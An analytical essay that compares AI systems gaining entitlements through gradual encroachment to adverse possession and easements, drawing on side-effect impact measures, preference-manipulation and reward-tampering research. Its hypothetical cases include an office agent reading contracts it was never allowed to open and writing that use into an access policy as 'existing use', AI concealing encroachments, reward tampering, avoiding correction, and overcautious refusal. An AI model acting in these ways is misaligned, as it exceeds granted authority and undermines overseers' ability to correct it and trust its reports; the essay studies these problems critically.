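In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that Anthropic's constitutional language risks obscuring who has the power to shape Claude's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Supporters of the current-law view would probably agree, since neither the company nor the householder had any say in the constitution.

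### Having a right and using it

The law usually lets people use their rights without requiring them to, so an AI can obey the law and still decline a gain. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relationships between people. He separated these and matched each with the position of the other party. After twenty years, the company has all four kinds of right:

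| The company has | What it means in the yard | The householder has |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | The householder must not block the robots | A duty |
| A liberty | The company does no wrong by crossing | No claim that the robots stay out |
| A power | The company can give up the easement by deed | A liability to have their own position changed |
| An immunity | The householder cannot cancel the easement | A disability, meaning no power to cancel |

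A liberty to cross is the absence of a duty not to cross. It does not imply a duty to cross, so the company also obeys the law if it sends its robots round by the road.

The householder, however, does have a duty to leave the path open. If a new owner asks an AI assistant to redesign the garden, the assistant must keep the path clear, or it will lead the owner into breaking the law. The law therefore requires the householder's AI not to reopen the matter, but only permits the company's AI to claim the right or rely on it. Anyone who thinks the company's AI must help to use the path needs a further argument.

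The best further argument is that the liberty to use the path belongs to the company. A manager who tells the routing software to use it is giving a lawful instruction, and software that refuses takes away a choice that the law gives the company. Employees must normally follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that are loyal within the law.

This is a good objection to an AI that quietly reroutes the robots, but not to one that raises the matter and lets the manager decide. It also doesn't show that an AI must draft the company's application to register the right. If the AI openly declines, the company can have a solicitor do it and loses only some convenience. The company may also want its AI to decline, since directors can decide that good relations with the neighbours are worth a few extra minutes on each delivery.

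Declining is harder when title passes automatically. If the company fenced off the corner of the yard and the land was unregistered, the householder's title would normally end after twelve years, without any application from the company. To give the corner back, the company would have to transfer the land, which an AI could only recommend. With registered land, the company has to apply for title, and an AI could decline to help with the application.

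Easements are less straightforward. Under the Prescription Act 1832, the company's right remains incomplete until there is a lawsuit about it. But if a court presumes a lost grant, it treats the right as already existing. The company would probably keep its easement if the robots merely stopped using the path, because English courts are slow to infer from disuse that someone has abandoned a right of way. A later owner of the depot could then start using the path again. An AI that wanted to restore the householder's position would have to persuade the company to release the easement formally.

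### Where there is little law to follow

The yard has a title plan, and courts have been deciding disputes about paths for centuries, but the law on other boundaries that matter for AI is much less settled. An assistant that adds one more reminder each week gradually takes more of its user's attention. Many countries regulate unsolicited marketing, but there is little law on how often an assistant may interrupt its own user, or on whether years of tolerating interruptions affect the user's right to object.

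The law on data is more detailed but uneven. In Britain and the European Union, silence does not count as consent to the use of personal data, although a company may have other legal grounds for using it. A supplier's prices are not usually personal data, so their protection depends mainly on contracts and the law of confidence.

Even criminal law can be unclear about delegated access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a federal computer-crime statute covers people who open files or folders that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. The Court left open whether the limits must be technical or can also come from a contract or policy. Only an instruction barred the office agent from the contracts, so in America it might be unclear whether the agent had broken the law at all.

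An AI told to honour whatever the law recognises would get little guidance in such cases. It might even treat the absence of a law as permission, which would repeat the mistake of treating the householder's silence as consent. A legislature that has passed no law about agents opening folders may never have considered the issue. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law often doesn't address important moral questions and captures only a small part of a community's values.

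A supporter of the current-law view could reply that the law still counts even where it is sparse. Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing from agency law, under which agents must keep within their authority and sometimes have to ask their principal what an instruction means. An AI that followed these rules would ask before opening the contracts. They also suggest adapting lawyers' method of reasoning from earlier cases to new ones. This works fairly well for delegated access, because there is a long history of cases about people exceeding their employers' instructions. It is less promising for attention, where there are few cases.

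Analogies can also mislead an AI. If it looked for law on long toleration, it might find the rule on easements and conclude that a year of reading the contracts had earned it a right to read them. An AI that applied the rule without its safeguards, such as the long fixed period and the tribunal, would be worse than one that admitted there was no rule for its case.

Supporters might also hope that new law will fill the gaps, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even for ordinary agents, habits may form well before legislation is passed. Until then, an AI could defer to the law where it exists and follow other standards elsewhere, but someone would have to choose those standards, which brings back the original disagreement. OpenAI's answer for agents is that the user's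 original instruction sets the limit, which at least leaves the choice to the person who assigned the task.

### When encroachment changes the law

The law can change in response to encroachment. Suppose that the company's robots cut through 300,000 front gardens and that after five years many customers depend on the deliveries. The company tells Parliament that enforcing the law of trespass would end cheap deliveries, and Parliament gives delivery robots a right to cross any unfenced garden. The company has then gained more in five years, and everywhere at once, than long use could have given it in twenty. An AI that deferred to the law would have to accept the new right.

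An AI agent in an office could shape the rules that govern it without lobbying. Suppose the administrator asks the agent to draft the new access policy, and the agent lists its own practice of reading the contracts as "existing use". If the administrator signs the draft without checking, the agent gains a permission it wrote itself.

Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems could shape the law that is meant to govern them. They compare this to *legal endogeneity*, in which the people or organisations that a law is supposed to control end up controlling the law. They think this could make the law less legitimate and less useful for controlling AI. They suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving important legal decisions to humans. These precautions would protect future laws, but they do not cover how an AI should treat a right that somebody has already gained in this way.

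One reply is that legislatures often legalise what people are already doing, sometimes for good reasons. After five years of watching the robots, Parliament might reasonably decide that they do little harm. Householders can lobby too. An AI that refused to recognise the new right because it distrusted the company's influence would be judging Parliament, a much larger power than deciding who may use one path. The reply is strong if Parliament knew how the practice had started and heard from the people it affected. It is much weaker for the access policy, because the administrator did not know that nobody had ever approved the agent's reading.

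Supporters of the current-law view could also say that deference extends to a law's purpose. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter, and not to exploit "legal zero-days", undiscovered weaknesses in legal rules. They add that most laws assume human abilities and limits. The rule on long use settles old disputes, and the people who developed it probably did not imagine a company using software to plan thousands of small crossings and wait for each to become a right.

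An AI that followed the spirit of the law would refuse to plan twenty years of crossings to gain an easement, but it would have to refuse anyway because the crossings would be trespasses. Whether it follows the spirit of the law matters more once the twenty years are over. English courts do not generally ask whether a person who used a path openly was hoping to gain a right, so an AI that disregarded the easement because the person had hoped to gain it would be replacing the current law with its own interpretation.

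An AI can do more to prevent this problem while the law or policy is still being written. When the agent drafts the access policy, it can note beside the entry that nobody approved its reading of the contracts. The administrator can then decide whether to allow it, and the agent can defer to an actual decision.

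## Baseline entitlements and the moment from which to measure

The main alternative to deferring to current law is for an AI to respect *baseline entitlements*, those people had before the encroachment or would have had without it. On this view, twenty years of crossing the yard give the robots no better claim to it than they had on the first day. A court might enforce the company's easement, but the AI would still regard the corner as the householder's and advise the company not to use it. Blocking the path would be unlawful, so the position is easier to defend as a guide to what an AI should advise or decline to do than as a licence to restore old boundaries itself.

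Its main attraction is that an encroacher gains nothing by waiting. But "had" and "would have had" can give different boundaries. The householder had the whole corner on the day the robots arrived. Without the robots, the householder might since have sold part of it, or given a strip to the council for a wider pavement. Researchers faced much the same ambiguity when they tried to stop AI systems from causing needless damage.

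### Three baselines from research on side effects

A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, simply because nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general way to discourage such damage without listing everything a robot should leave alone. Their agents learn by trying to collect as much numerical reward as possible. At each step, the agent receives

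r − β · d(s ; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a *baseline state* for comparison. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that distance counts against the agent.

The researchers compared three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began work. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Alexander Turner and others introduced, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. This differs slightly from the world in which the agent stops now, which would include the effects of the last action.

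Each of the first two baselines can make an agent behave badly. In one small test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish away. Agents using the starting state did this with two of the three distance measures in the study. An AI looking after the yard might likewise interfere with a householder who wanted to dig a pond, because there was no pond when the robots arrived.

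In another test world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline and the agent keeps being penalised for it. Many agents with this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Stepwise inaction prevents it because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it, and then treats the change as part of the baseline.

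### The robots' path in numbers

That last feature suits the vase but not the yard. Suppose the robots' route moves in steps of half a metre. Each step takes them 0.5 m past the line that people currently accept as the edge of the yard, and the AI allows itself to go up to 0.5 m past its baseline. If nobody opposes a step, the accepted line moves to the new edge of the path. Write xₙ for the distance into the yard after n steps. If the AI measures from the current line, each step begins where the last one ended:

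xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + 0.5, so x₂₀ = 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.

Stepwise inaction gives the same result. If the AI had done nothing instead of making its latest move, the path would still be where it was one step earlier. Each move is therefore a deviation of exactly 0.5 m, which the AI allows. If the AI measures from the starting state instead, the second step already exceeds the allowed deviation.

The never-acted baseline depends on what the owner would have done without the AI's encroachment. If the owner would have kept the whole yard, the baseline gives the same limit as the starting state. If the owner would have given up 3 m anyway, the AI measures from 3 m.

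| Baseline | Where the AI measures from at step 20 | How far into the yard it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Current line | 9.5 m | 10 m |
| Stepwise inaction | 9.5 m | 10 m |
| Starting state | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Never acted, if the owner would have kept the yard | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Never acted, if the owner would have given up 3 m | 3 m | 3.5 m |

Even the strictest of these limits leaves the robots half a metre inside the yard, which is still a trespass. The allowance makes sense only as a margin for errors in the map.

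Krakovna and colleagues penalise even small deviations, but under stepwise inaction the total penalty can still be too small to deter encroachment. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per metre of deviation. Under stepwise inaction, an AI whose path creeps 10 m into a yard in twenty equal steps incurs 20 × 0.5 = 10 points in total. If the AI measures from the starting state, it is penalised at every step for its whole distance into the yard. That comes to 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + … + 10 = 105 points, plus another 10 points for each further step it stays there. The shorter route saves time on every delivery, so a company that expects to use it for decades could easily decide that the savings outweigh the one-off 10-point penalty under stepwise inaction.

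An agent's action can also have delayed effects, as when it puts a vase on a moving belt. To detect these, Krakovna and colleagues add *rollouts*, which predict what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent then did nothing. A rollout would detect a crossing that by itself turned twenty years of trespass into a right. But a court probably wouldn't find that one missed delivery had interrupted twenty years of use, so no single crossing makes that difference.

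The choice of what to measure matters too. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach other possible states of the world. One version penalises only irreversible changes. It might penalise the crossings hardly at all, because the robots can leave the yard whenever their software sends them another way. After twenty years, however, the householder cannot make them leave. An AI concerned with entitlements would have to measure the householder's options as well as its own.

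### Undoing one's own effects

Offsetting is a defect when it leads an agent to break a vase it has just saved, but the baseline position requires the robots to offset their encroachment. An AI that keeps being penalised for a path 10 m inside the yard has a reason to move the path back.

Researchers soon found other cases in which offsetting is desirable. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. Under stepwise inaction, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) proposes a way to tell good offsetting from bad. On this proposal, an agent should not undo the results the task was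 meant to achieve, such as the intact vase, but it may well be right to undo what it did only as a means, such as opening the door.

The robots cross the yard only to deliver parcels. By this test, an AI should move the path back and leave the parcels with the customers. An AI that tried to recreate the world without itself would also have to take back the parcels.

Lindner and colleagues also describe offsetting as an agent covering up its tracks, which suggests another way it could go wrong in the yard. The company could re-lay the turf so that the lawn looked as it did on the first day, and still keep the easement. An AI that wants to restore entitlements therefore has to compare who held which rights before and after, as well as how the lawn looked.

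Neither Krakovna nor Lindner and colleagues had a baseline that reliably encouraged only the good kind of offsetting. One of Krakovna's suggestions was to restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. This protects the vase, because the agent has nothing to undo once it has earned the reward. But if the robots earned a reward for each parcel, the baseline would restart with every delivery, and the path could creep 10 m again.

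The choice of baseline remains unsettled. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) takes the baseline as given and leaves the choice to future work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considers the same three options and adopts stepwise inaction, partly because it does not penalise the same action repeatedly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related method and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees would not protect the yard if the AI measured each violation from the path's latest position.

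In a comment on her post, Krakovna wrote that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to avoid blaming the agent for changes it did not cause. These baselines can therefore help show how much of the corner the householder lost because of the robots, but a further argument has to explain why the householder should get it back.

### When an AI changes what people want

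In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch lists changes in human preferences and penalties for side effects among the problems that a better account of boundaries might help solve. The problem of changing preferences is much like the creeping path. Suppose an AI ignores the line on the ground and tries to avoid doing anything the householder objects to. If the householder slowly gets used to the robots, the AI can go further into the yard without meeting an objection.

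Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. They represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given moment by a "cognitive state", θ. Each possible θ has its own way of scoring what the AI does. A policy π, meaning the AI's way of choosing actions, influences the person over H steps if

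P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop),

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. In words, the AI influences people if their states of mind are likely to develop differently from how they would have developed without it. This is the never-acted baseline applied to a mind.

Carroll and colleagues then ask whose preferences the AI should serve, and compare eight answers. The one closest to the current line scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Their example of what can go wrong is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first one the AI shows him scores −100, but seeing it changes him, so each later one scores 100. After three steps the total is 100, and the AI does best by turning Bob into someone he did not want to become.

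An AI could instead keep to what the person wanted at the start. This would protect a householder whose resistance the robots had worn down, but it can lock in outdated wishes. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, it would turn him back whenever he began to change his mind. A householder who welcomed the robots in the first year might have a toddler by the fifth and no longer welcome them, but the AI would still act on the earlier wish. Sometimes, though, people want their earlier wishes to prevail. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. It is not obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

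A third answer is to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI. These can change over time, so the person's first wishes do not bind forever. But the AI then gives no weight to improvements it helped bring about. A householder who disliked the idea of robots and came to enjoy them would count as someone who still disliked them. The AI may also have only a rough idea of how the person would have changed without it.

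One stricter answer is to allow the AI only policies that leave the natural development of people's preferences unchanged. Another is to let it act only if every version of the person, influenced or not, would be at least as satisfied as if it did nothing. The path through the yard would fail the second test if the householder minded the robots at first, even if the householder later grew fond of them. Both rules often leave the AI with nothing it may do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight answers either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

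Caution has less of a downside in the yard than in some of their examples. Staying out of the yard would delay a delivery robot by a few minutes, whereas a therapy chatbot that never influenced anyone would be useless.

Some AI systems can also change the rules by which they judge their own success. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *intended* reward function, which captures the task the user wants done, from the *implemented* one, which the machine runs. The user expects the two to match, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold, such as the AI not interfering with the feedback that trains it. An AI tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. The office agent influenced the access policy in a similar way when it listed its own reading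 of the contracts as "existing use".

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that is supposed to collect diamonds but at first earns rewards for collecting rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares changes the rewards directly. An ordinary agent uses the squares to set rewards for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its present reward function, so that changing the function gains it nothing directly. But if the agent also realises that a correction would alter its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which locks in a mistaken instruction. An agent that ignores the effect of corrections on its later behaviour doesn't avoid the user or touch the squares, and it collects the diamonds.

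Another remedy is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This is close to the never-acted baseline. The agent then has no reason to manipulate the user, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the householder sees how the robots behave, decides they are harmless, and sells the company a strip that would not otherwise have been for sale. An AI that relied only on what would have happened under the safe policy would treat using the strip as trespass, even though the company had paid for it.

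### Objections to measuring from an earlier line

**Almost every property title has a wrong in its history.** The householder's yard may once have been part of a common that a landlord enclosed without compensating the people who grazed cows there, and the landlord's own title may have gone back to a conquest. If an AI disregards the company's right because that right began with a trespass, it seems the AI should also disregard the householder's title. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a holding is just only if its history is just. He asked how far back the correction of old injustices should go, but did not settle the question.

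An AI can measure from the day the robots arrived without claiming that the boundary was just on that day. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early paper on side effects, gives a modest reason for leaving things as they are: the world already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. But after twenty years the path is also part of how things are, and people may have planned around it. The AI therefore also needs the own-wrong principle. The company's robots made the path, but neither they nor the company enclosed the common. It is a separate question whether changed circumstances can make an old wrongful holding just.

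The starting date has to stay fixed as well. If every software update reset the baseline, twenty updates of half a metre each would again add up to 10 m. The baseline should date from when the company first sent its robots, and it should stay the same in new versions of the software.

**Nobody knows what would have happened.** Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a small action can make the world later differ greatly from the baseline in ways that do not matter. Without the robots, different people might be living in the house after twenty years. If there is a 50% chance that they would have given up 3 m, the average is 1.5 m, which puts the boundary where it would not be in either case. An AI can reduce the problem by comparing only a few things, such as where the boundary lies and who agreed to move it. It can avoid most of the guesswork by measuring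 from the starting state, which it can look up on a title plan.

Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. A robot that stops halfway across the yard is still on the lawn. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. They suggest following the road as a better default, but note that such defaults are difficult to define for every task. For delivery robots, though, following the road is the right default.

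**An AI that chooses the baseline is judging a case in which it has a stake.** In the table, each metre the owner would supposedly have given up allows the company another metre of path. An AI working for the company therefore has a motive, or at least a bias from its instructions, to assume the owner would have given up a lot. Measuring from the starting state leaves less room for this, though somebody still has to choose the date and the map.

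The simplest precaution is to record the line before the first delivery, when nobody has anything to gain from moving it, and to give the householder a copy. If the two sides later disagree, somebody outside the company should decide. The AI can also ask the householder. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. In the yard, this would be the route the AI would have followed if it had left every step to the householder. For past steps that route is another guess, but the AI can find out the next step by asking. Developers should not assume that an agent will ask without suitable training. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of an agent learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

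The most serious objection to measuring everything from the starting state is that the owner may really have agreed to move the boundary. If the householder sold a strip to the company for a fair price, an AI that still treated the strip as the householder's would override the householder's decision in the name of protecting the householder. The never-acted baseline has the same fault if the sale would not have happened without the robots.

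### Removing only what the AI's own crossings caused

A narrower rule avoids much of this. The AI disregards a change in entitlements only if its own crossings without consent caused it. The AI compares the actual world with one in which it took the road whenever it lacked permission to cross, but otherwise acted the same. In that world, the robots still deliver parcels and the householder can still do business with the company.

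Suppose the path now reaches 10 m into the yard. The householder sold the first 2 m to the company in the fourth year and opened the next 3 m to the public as a footpath in the tenth, both for reasons unrelated to the trespass. The robots gradually encroached on the other 5 m, and the company eventually gained an easement over it. An AI that followed current law would accept all 10 m, and one that measured from the starting state would accept none. Under the narrower rule, the AI accepts the first 5 m and treats the rest as the householder's.

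The rule should count only concessions that people actually made. An owner who would have given 3 m to the council has not given it to the company, and one who would have sold the strip for £500 has not been paid. Such facts might help the two sides agree on a price now, but they do not show that the company already has the land.

The rule is harder to apply to a sale that the trespasses influenced. Suppose the householder sold the first 2 m only after watching the robots cross the lawn and seeing that they were careful. A strict causal test would cancel the sale, because without the trespasses the householder would not have learned this. But the householder made an informed choice and may be glad of it. The sale deserves much less respect if the householder sold the strip for £50 because letters of complaint had achieved nothing and the robots were going to come anyway.

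Users are supposed to update the reward function as they learn, so Everitt and colleagues count an AI's influence on it as tampering only if the AI made one of the necessary conditions fail. For a sale, the conditions would include that the householder knew what was for sale, could refuse, and could expect a refusal to keep the robots out. The careful robots left those conditions intact, but the company that ignored complaints did not. An AI should therefore let an owner's real decision change the baseline, even if its own behaviour affected the decision, unless its encroachments deprived the owner of a fair chance to say no.

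This version of the rule answers the objection about history reasonably well, because the AI does not reopen the enclosure of the common or any other wrong it had no part in. It also requires less guesswork, since the AI traces the effects of particular crossings, most of which it has logged, rather than imagining twenty years without robots. But it only partly answers the objection about judging one's own cause, because the AI still has to decide which crossings had consent and may be too ready to find it. One reasonable response is to treat doubtful crossings as unconsented when advising the company. If that is wrong, the company may take a longer route than it needed to, which it can correct later, whereas the householder loses part of the yard if the AI wrongly assumes consent.

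In the office, the agent would disregard the "existing use" entry because its own unauthorised reading produced it. But if the administrator learned how the entry arose and still approved the access, the agent could read the contracts, even if nobody would have thought to give it access had it stayed in its own folder.

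## The incentive to encroach and the return of gains

An AI that will honour the robots' right to the path after twenty years has a reason to send the robots into the yard in the first year. Each month without a complaint saves time on deliveries and brings a permanent right closer. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the householder is to object, what the AI would lose if that happened, and what the right would be worth.

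### The expected value of an encroachment

In each of a series of equal periods, the householder objects with probability p. If the householder objects, the encroacher loses c and the use ends for good. Otherwise, the encroacher gains b and the use continues. After n periods without an objection, the use becomes a right worth V. The chance of getting through a period without an objection is q = 1 − p.

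The encroacher is certain to reach the first period, reaches the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. These probabilities add up to (1 − qⁿ)/p, the number of periods it can expect to reach. Each of those periods is worth q·b − p·c on average, and the encroacher gains the right with probability qⁿ. The expected value of encroaching is therefore

(q·b − p·c) · (1 − qⁿ)/p + qⁿ · V.

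Suppose p = 0.2, b = 1, c = 5 and n = 10. Each period is then worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on average, and the encroacher can expect to reach about 4.5 of them. If it can gain no right, encroaching is worth about −0.9, so it should stay out. But it has an 11% chance of getting through all ten periods. If the right is worth V = 50, that chance adds about 5.4, which makes encroaching worth about +4.5. Encroaching breaks even when V is about 8.3.

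The incentive grows as the deadline approaches. After nine unopposed periods, one more is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × 50 = 39.8. So an AI that entered the yard because of a faulty map, and discovered the fault late, could have a much stronger reason to keep quiet about it than it had to start crossing.

With these numbers, an AI that would decline the right has no reason to encroach, but it may have one if objections are less likely. At p = 0.1, each period is worth +0.4 on average, and encroaching is worth about +2.6 even with no right at the end. In general, encroaching has a positive expected value without the right whenever p is below b/(b + c), which is one in six here, and small, gradual steps can easily push p below that. To remove the incentive, the AI must also give up the benefit it had along the way, which sets b to zero and lowers the value at p = 0.1 to about −3.3.

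| Chance of an objection in each period | AI keeps everything (V = 50) | AI declines the right | AI also gives up the interim benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4.5 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | +20.0 | +2.6 | −3.3 |
| 0.01 | +54.2 | +9.0 | −0.5 |

The last column assumes that the AI gives back the interim benefit however the use ends, even if nobody complains. In the bottom row, where people hardly ever object, an AI that gave back everything would still lose very little by encroaching. Returning gains removes the incentive to encroach, but the AI's reason to refrain has to come from respect for the boundary itself.

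### What the formula assumes

The numbers are invented, and the formula is greatly simplified. It assumes that the encroacher cares only about the average outcome, that the right is certain after n unopposed periods, and that a gain is worth the same however long it takes. If a gain counts 5% less for each period the company has to wait, the value of +4.5 falls to about +2.5.

A bigger simplification is that an objection is equally likely in every period, even after earlier periods have passed without one. Suppose instead that half of all householders never look out of the window and so never object, while the other half object with probability 0.4 in each period. The average chance of an objection in the first period is still 0.2, but the chance of getting through all ten periods without one rises from 11% to about 50%. Encroaching is then worth about +28 with the right and about +3.3 without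 it, so declining the right is again not enough to remove the incentive to encroach.

The formula also describes a single yard. A neighbour who tried this once would have an 89% chance of getting a quarrel and no path, which might deter most people whatever the average payoff. Automation makes it cheap for a company to send robots across 10,000 yards, where it could expect to gain about 1,070 rights of way with much less risk.

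### Whether an AI or its deployer has the incentive

A routing program that looks for short trips does not estimate what an easement will be worth in twenty years, but the incentive to encroach can still affect it. If the company tests several versions and keeps whichever delivers most cheaply, it will tend to keep those that cut across other people's land. This selection depends on the time saved this month, not on a right that may arise decades later, so for such software giving up the interim benefit matters more than declining the right.

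An agent built on a language model could do the calculation if asked. Whether such agents would act on the answer unprompted is an empirical question. The formula shows only what an AI would have reason to do if it cared about its deployer's gains and nothing else relevant.

The deployer is the more obvious party to worry about, since it receives both b and V. Even if the AI isn't scheming, the company can notice that its robots are earning it a right to a path. The AI's refusal to help at the end of the twenty years may barely change the company's expected gain. If a solicitor charges 2 to draft the application instead, a right worth 50 is still worth 48. To make the encroachment unprofitable at p = 0.2, the refusal would have to reduce the right's value by more than four-fifths.

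Once the twenty years have passed, giving up the path deprives the company of all of V and cannot deter crossings that have already happened. It deters crossings only if the company expected it from the beginning. An AI that decided each case at the end would often find a good reason to make an exception and keep the gain, and a company that knew this would keep crossing. The incentive argument therefore supports a policy that the AI or its deployer announces in advance much more than it supports giving up the gain in any particular case.

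### Honest mistakes and excessive caution

Nobody can deter a delivery robot from crossing land that its map wrongly shows as public pavement, but a company that can keep what it gains from such mistakes has less reason to check the map. In *Building Encroachment*, Chang (2023) compares the law in 52 jurisdictions and finds that denying protection to builders who encroach in bad faith is easy to justify on economic grounds. He adds that as mapping technology improves, encroachers are less likely to have acted in good faith. A delivery robot that can locate itself to within a few centimetres has even less excuse for encroaching than a builder.

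A strict rule could also make an AI too timid. If the robots stood to lose far more than they could gain by crossing a doubtful boundary, they might stay a metre away from every front garden and travel in traffic where the pavement is narrow. An office agent might refuse to open any file not named in its instructions.

Having the AI give up only what it gained reduces this danger. After an honest mistake, the company ends up roughly where it would have been if the robot had taken the road, so the AI has little reason to avoid crossings it reasonably believes are allowed. For the same reason, the rule only weakly deters deliberate crossings, since at worst the company breaks even, apart from the cost of an objection. Courts can impose penalties for deliberate wrongs, but an AI that knows a crossing is wrong can simply not make it.

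### Fennell's defence of the knowing trespasser

The law professor Lee Anne Fennell would draw almost the opposite lesson about knowledge. Fennell (2006), in *Efficient Trespass*, argues that only people who know they are trespassing, and who document that they know it, should be able to gain land by adverse possession. Her aim is to move land to someone who values it much more than its owner does when the two cannot make an ordinary sale.

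Woods (2013) explains in *The Case for Bad Faith Adverse Possession* how the trespass is supposed to reveal these values. A knowing trespasser weighs the prospect of owning the land against the risk of being sued or losing it before the statutory period ends. The more they value the land, the more risk they will accept. An owner who values the land highly is likely to interrupt the trespass. If the trespasser runs the risk for years and the owner never responds, the land is probably worth more to the trespasser. Someone who occupies land by mistake does not weigh these risks, so their occupation is much weaker evidence of who values it more.

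Fennell also rejects the label "bad faith". As Woods recounts, Fennell points out that bad faith usually implies fraud or furtiveness, while secret possession does not earn title. Wanting to own a piece of land is not immoral, and if the law turns a trespass into ownership, the legislature is responsible.

This is a serious argument for letting some encroachers keep what they gain, and it would suit an AI that crossed openly and knew exactly what it was doing. It does not suit the robots very well, because the company could write to the householder, who lives next to the path, and offer to buy a right of way. In a later essay, *Order with Outlaws?*, Fennell writes that people are unlikely to produce useful information when they break property law just to save money on something available at a competitive price. She is more interested in cases where an owner can block a transaction altogether.

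A trespass is also weaker evidence when a machine commits it. Sending a robot across a lawn costs the company almost nothing and carries little risk, so doing it does not show that the company values the lawn highly. The householder's silence about a few inches shows equally little. Fennell herself warns that any legal incentive to break property law weakens the signal a violation sends. She adds that letting violators keep what they take if they pay its market price would deter too few of them. In many settings she would keep penalties that exceed compensation, because anyone who breaks the law despite them reveals how much they want the thing.

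Fennell's requirement that trespassers document their knowledge would be useful for an AI. Woods describes one way to meet it, which is to send the owner an offer to buy. The offer proves that the trespasser knew whose land it was and tells the owner about the trespass. In the formula, it would raise p, the chance that the owner objects in each period. If p rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of encroaching would fall from +4.5 to about −3.9, even with a right worth 50 at the end. Encroaching would still be worthwhile if the land really was abandoned and nobody answered the letter, which is the situation Fennell thinks the doctrine should cover.

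Woods is not persuaded that Ireland should adopt the idea. She thinks documented knowledge is more cumbersome than the notice that registered owners get in England and Wales. She would also keep adverse possession for people who honestly mistook a boundary and grew attached to the land over many years. Courts may share her sympathy for honest possessors. Merrill reports that the legal historian Richard Helmholz surveyed most American decisions since 1966 and found that knowing trespassers seldom won title, although most commentators thought their state of mind should not matter. Other property lawyers have disputed Helmholz's reading of the cases.

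### What giving up a gain involves

Besides stopping, an AI that decides not to profit from its encroachment should first disclose what happened, because nobody can respond to an encroachment they don't know about. The routing AI would tell the company when the robots first entered the yard, how far the path has moved since, and why it believes the householder never agreed. The office agent would tell the administrator that "existing use" in the access policy refers to its own unauthorised reading. If it deleted its notes on the contracts first, it would destroy evidence the firm needs to decide what to tell its suppliers.

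The next step is to end the use. An AI can often do this within its existing authority by choosing another route or staying out of the folder, but the company would still have its easement.

*Disgorgement* means giving up the gain from a wrong, however much or little the victim lost. If the short cut saves two minutes on each of ten trips a day, and an hour of robot time costs the company £6, the company saves £2 a day, £730 a year and £14,600 over twenty years. The householder's loss in trodden grass and irritation might be £120. Compensation of £120 would leave the company with nearly all of its gain and a strong incentive to do the same elsewhere.

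The gain should be only what the company made or saved by using the short cut instead of the permitted route, not everything it earned from the deliveries. An AI can work this out from its logs, but the money belongs to the company, so only the company can pay it. The gain is harder to calculate in the office case, because if the firm negotiated a discount after the agent had compared suppliers' prices, it might have got part of that discount without the comparison.

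Restoration, or putting things back as they were, sometimes does more harm than leaving them alone. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Golden Press, Inc. v. Rylands* (1951), a company had put up a building with a 160-foot wall beside its neighbours' land. The wall stayed on the company's side, but its footings, seven to nine feet below the surface, extended two to three and a half inches onto the neighbours' land. The neighbours used the ground above as a driveway and an iris bed. Even a full strip of land three and a half inches wide would have been worth only about $55, but the trial court ordered the company to remove the footings.

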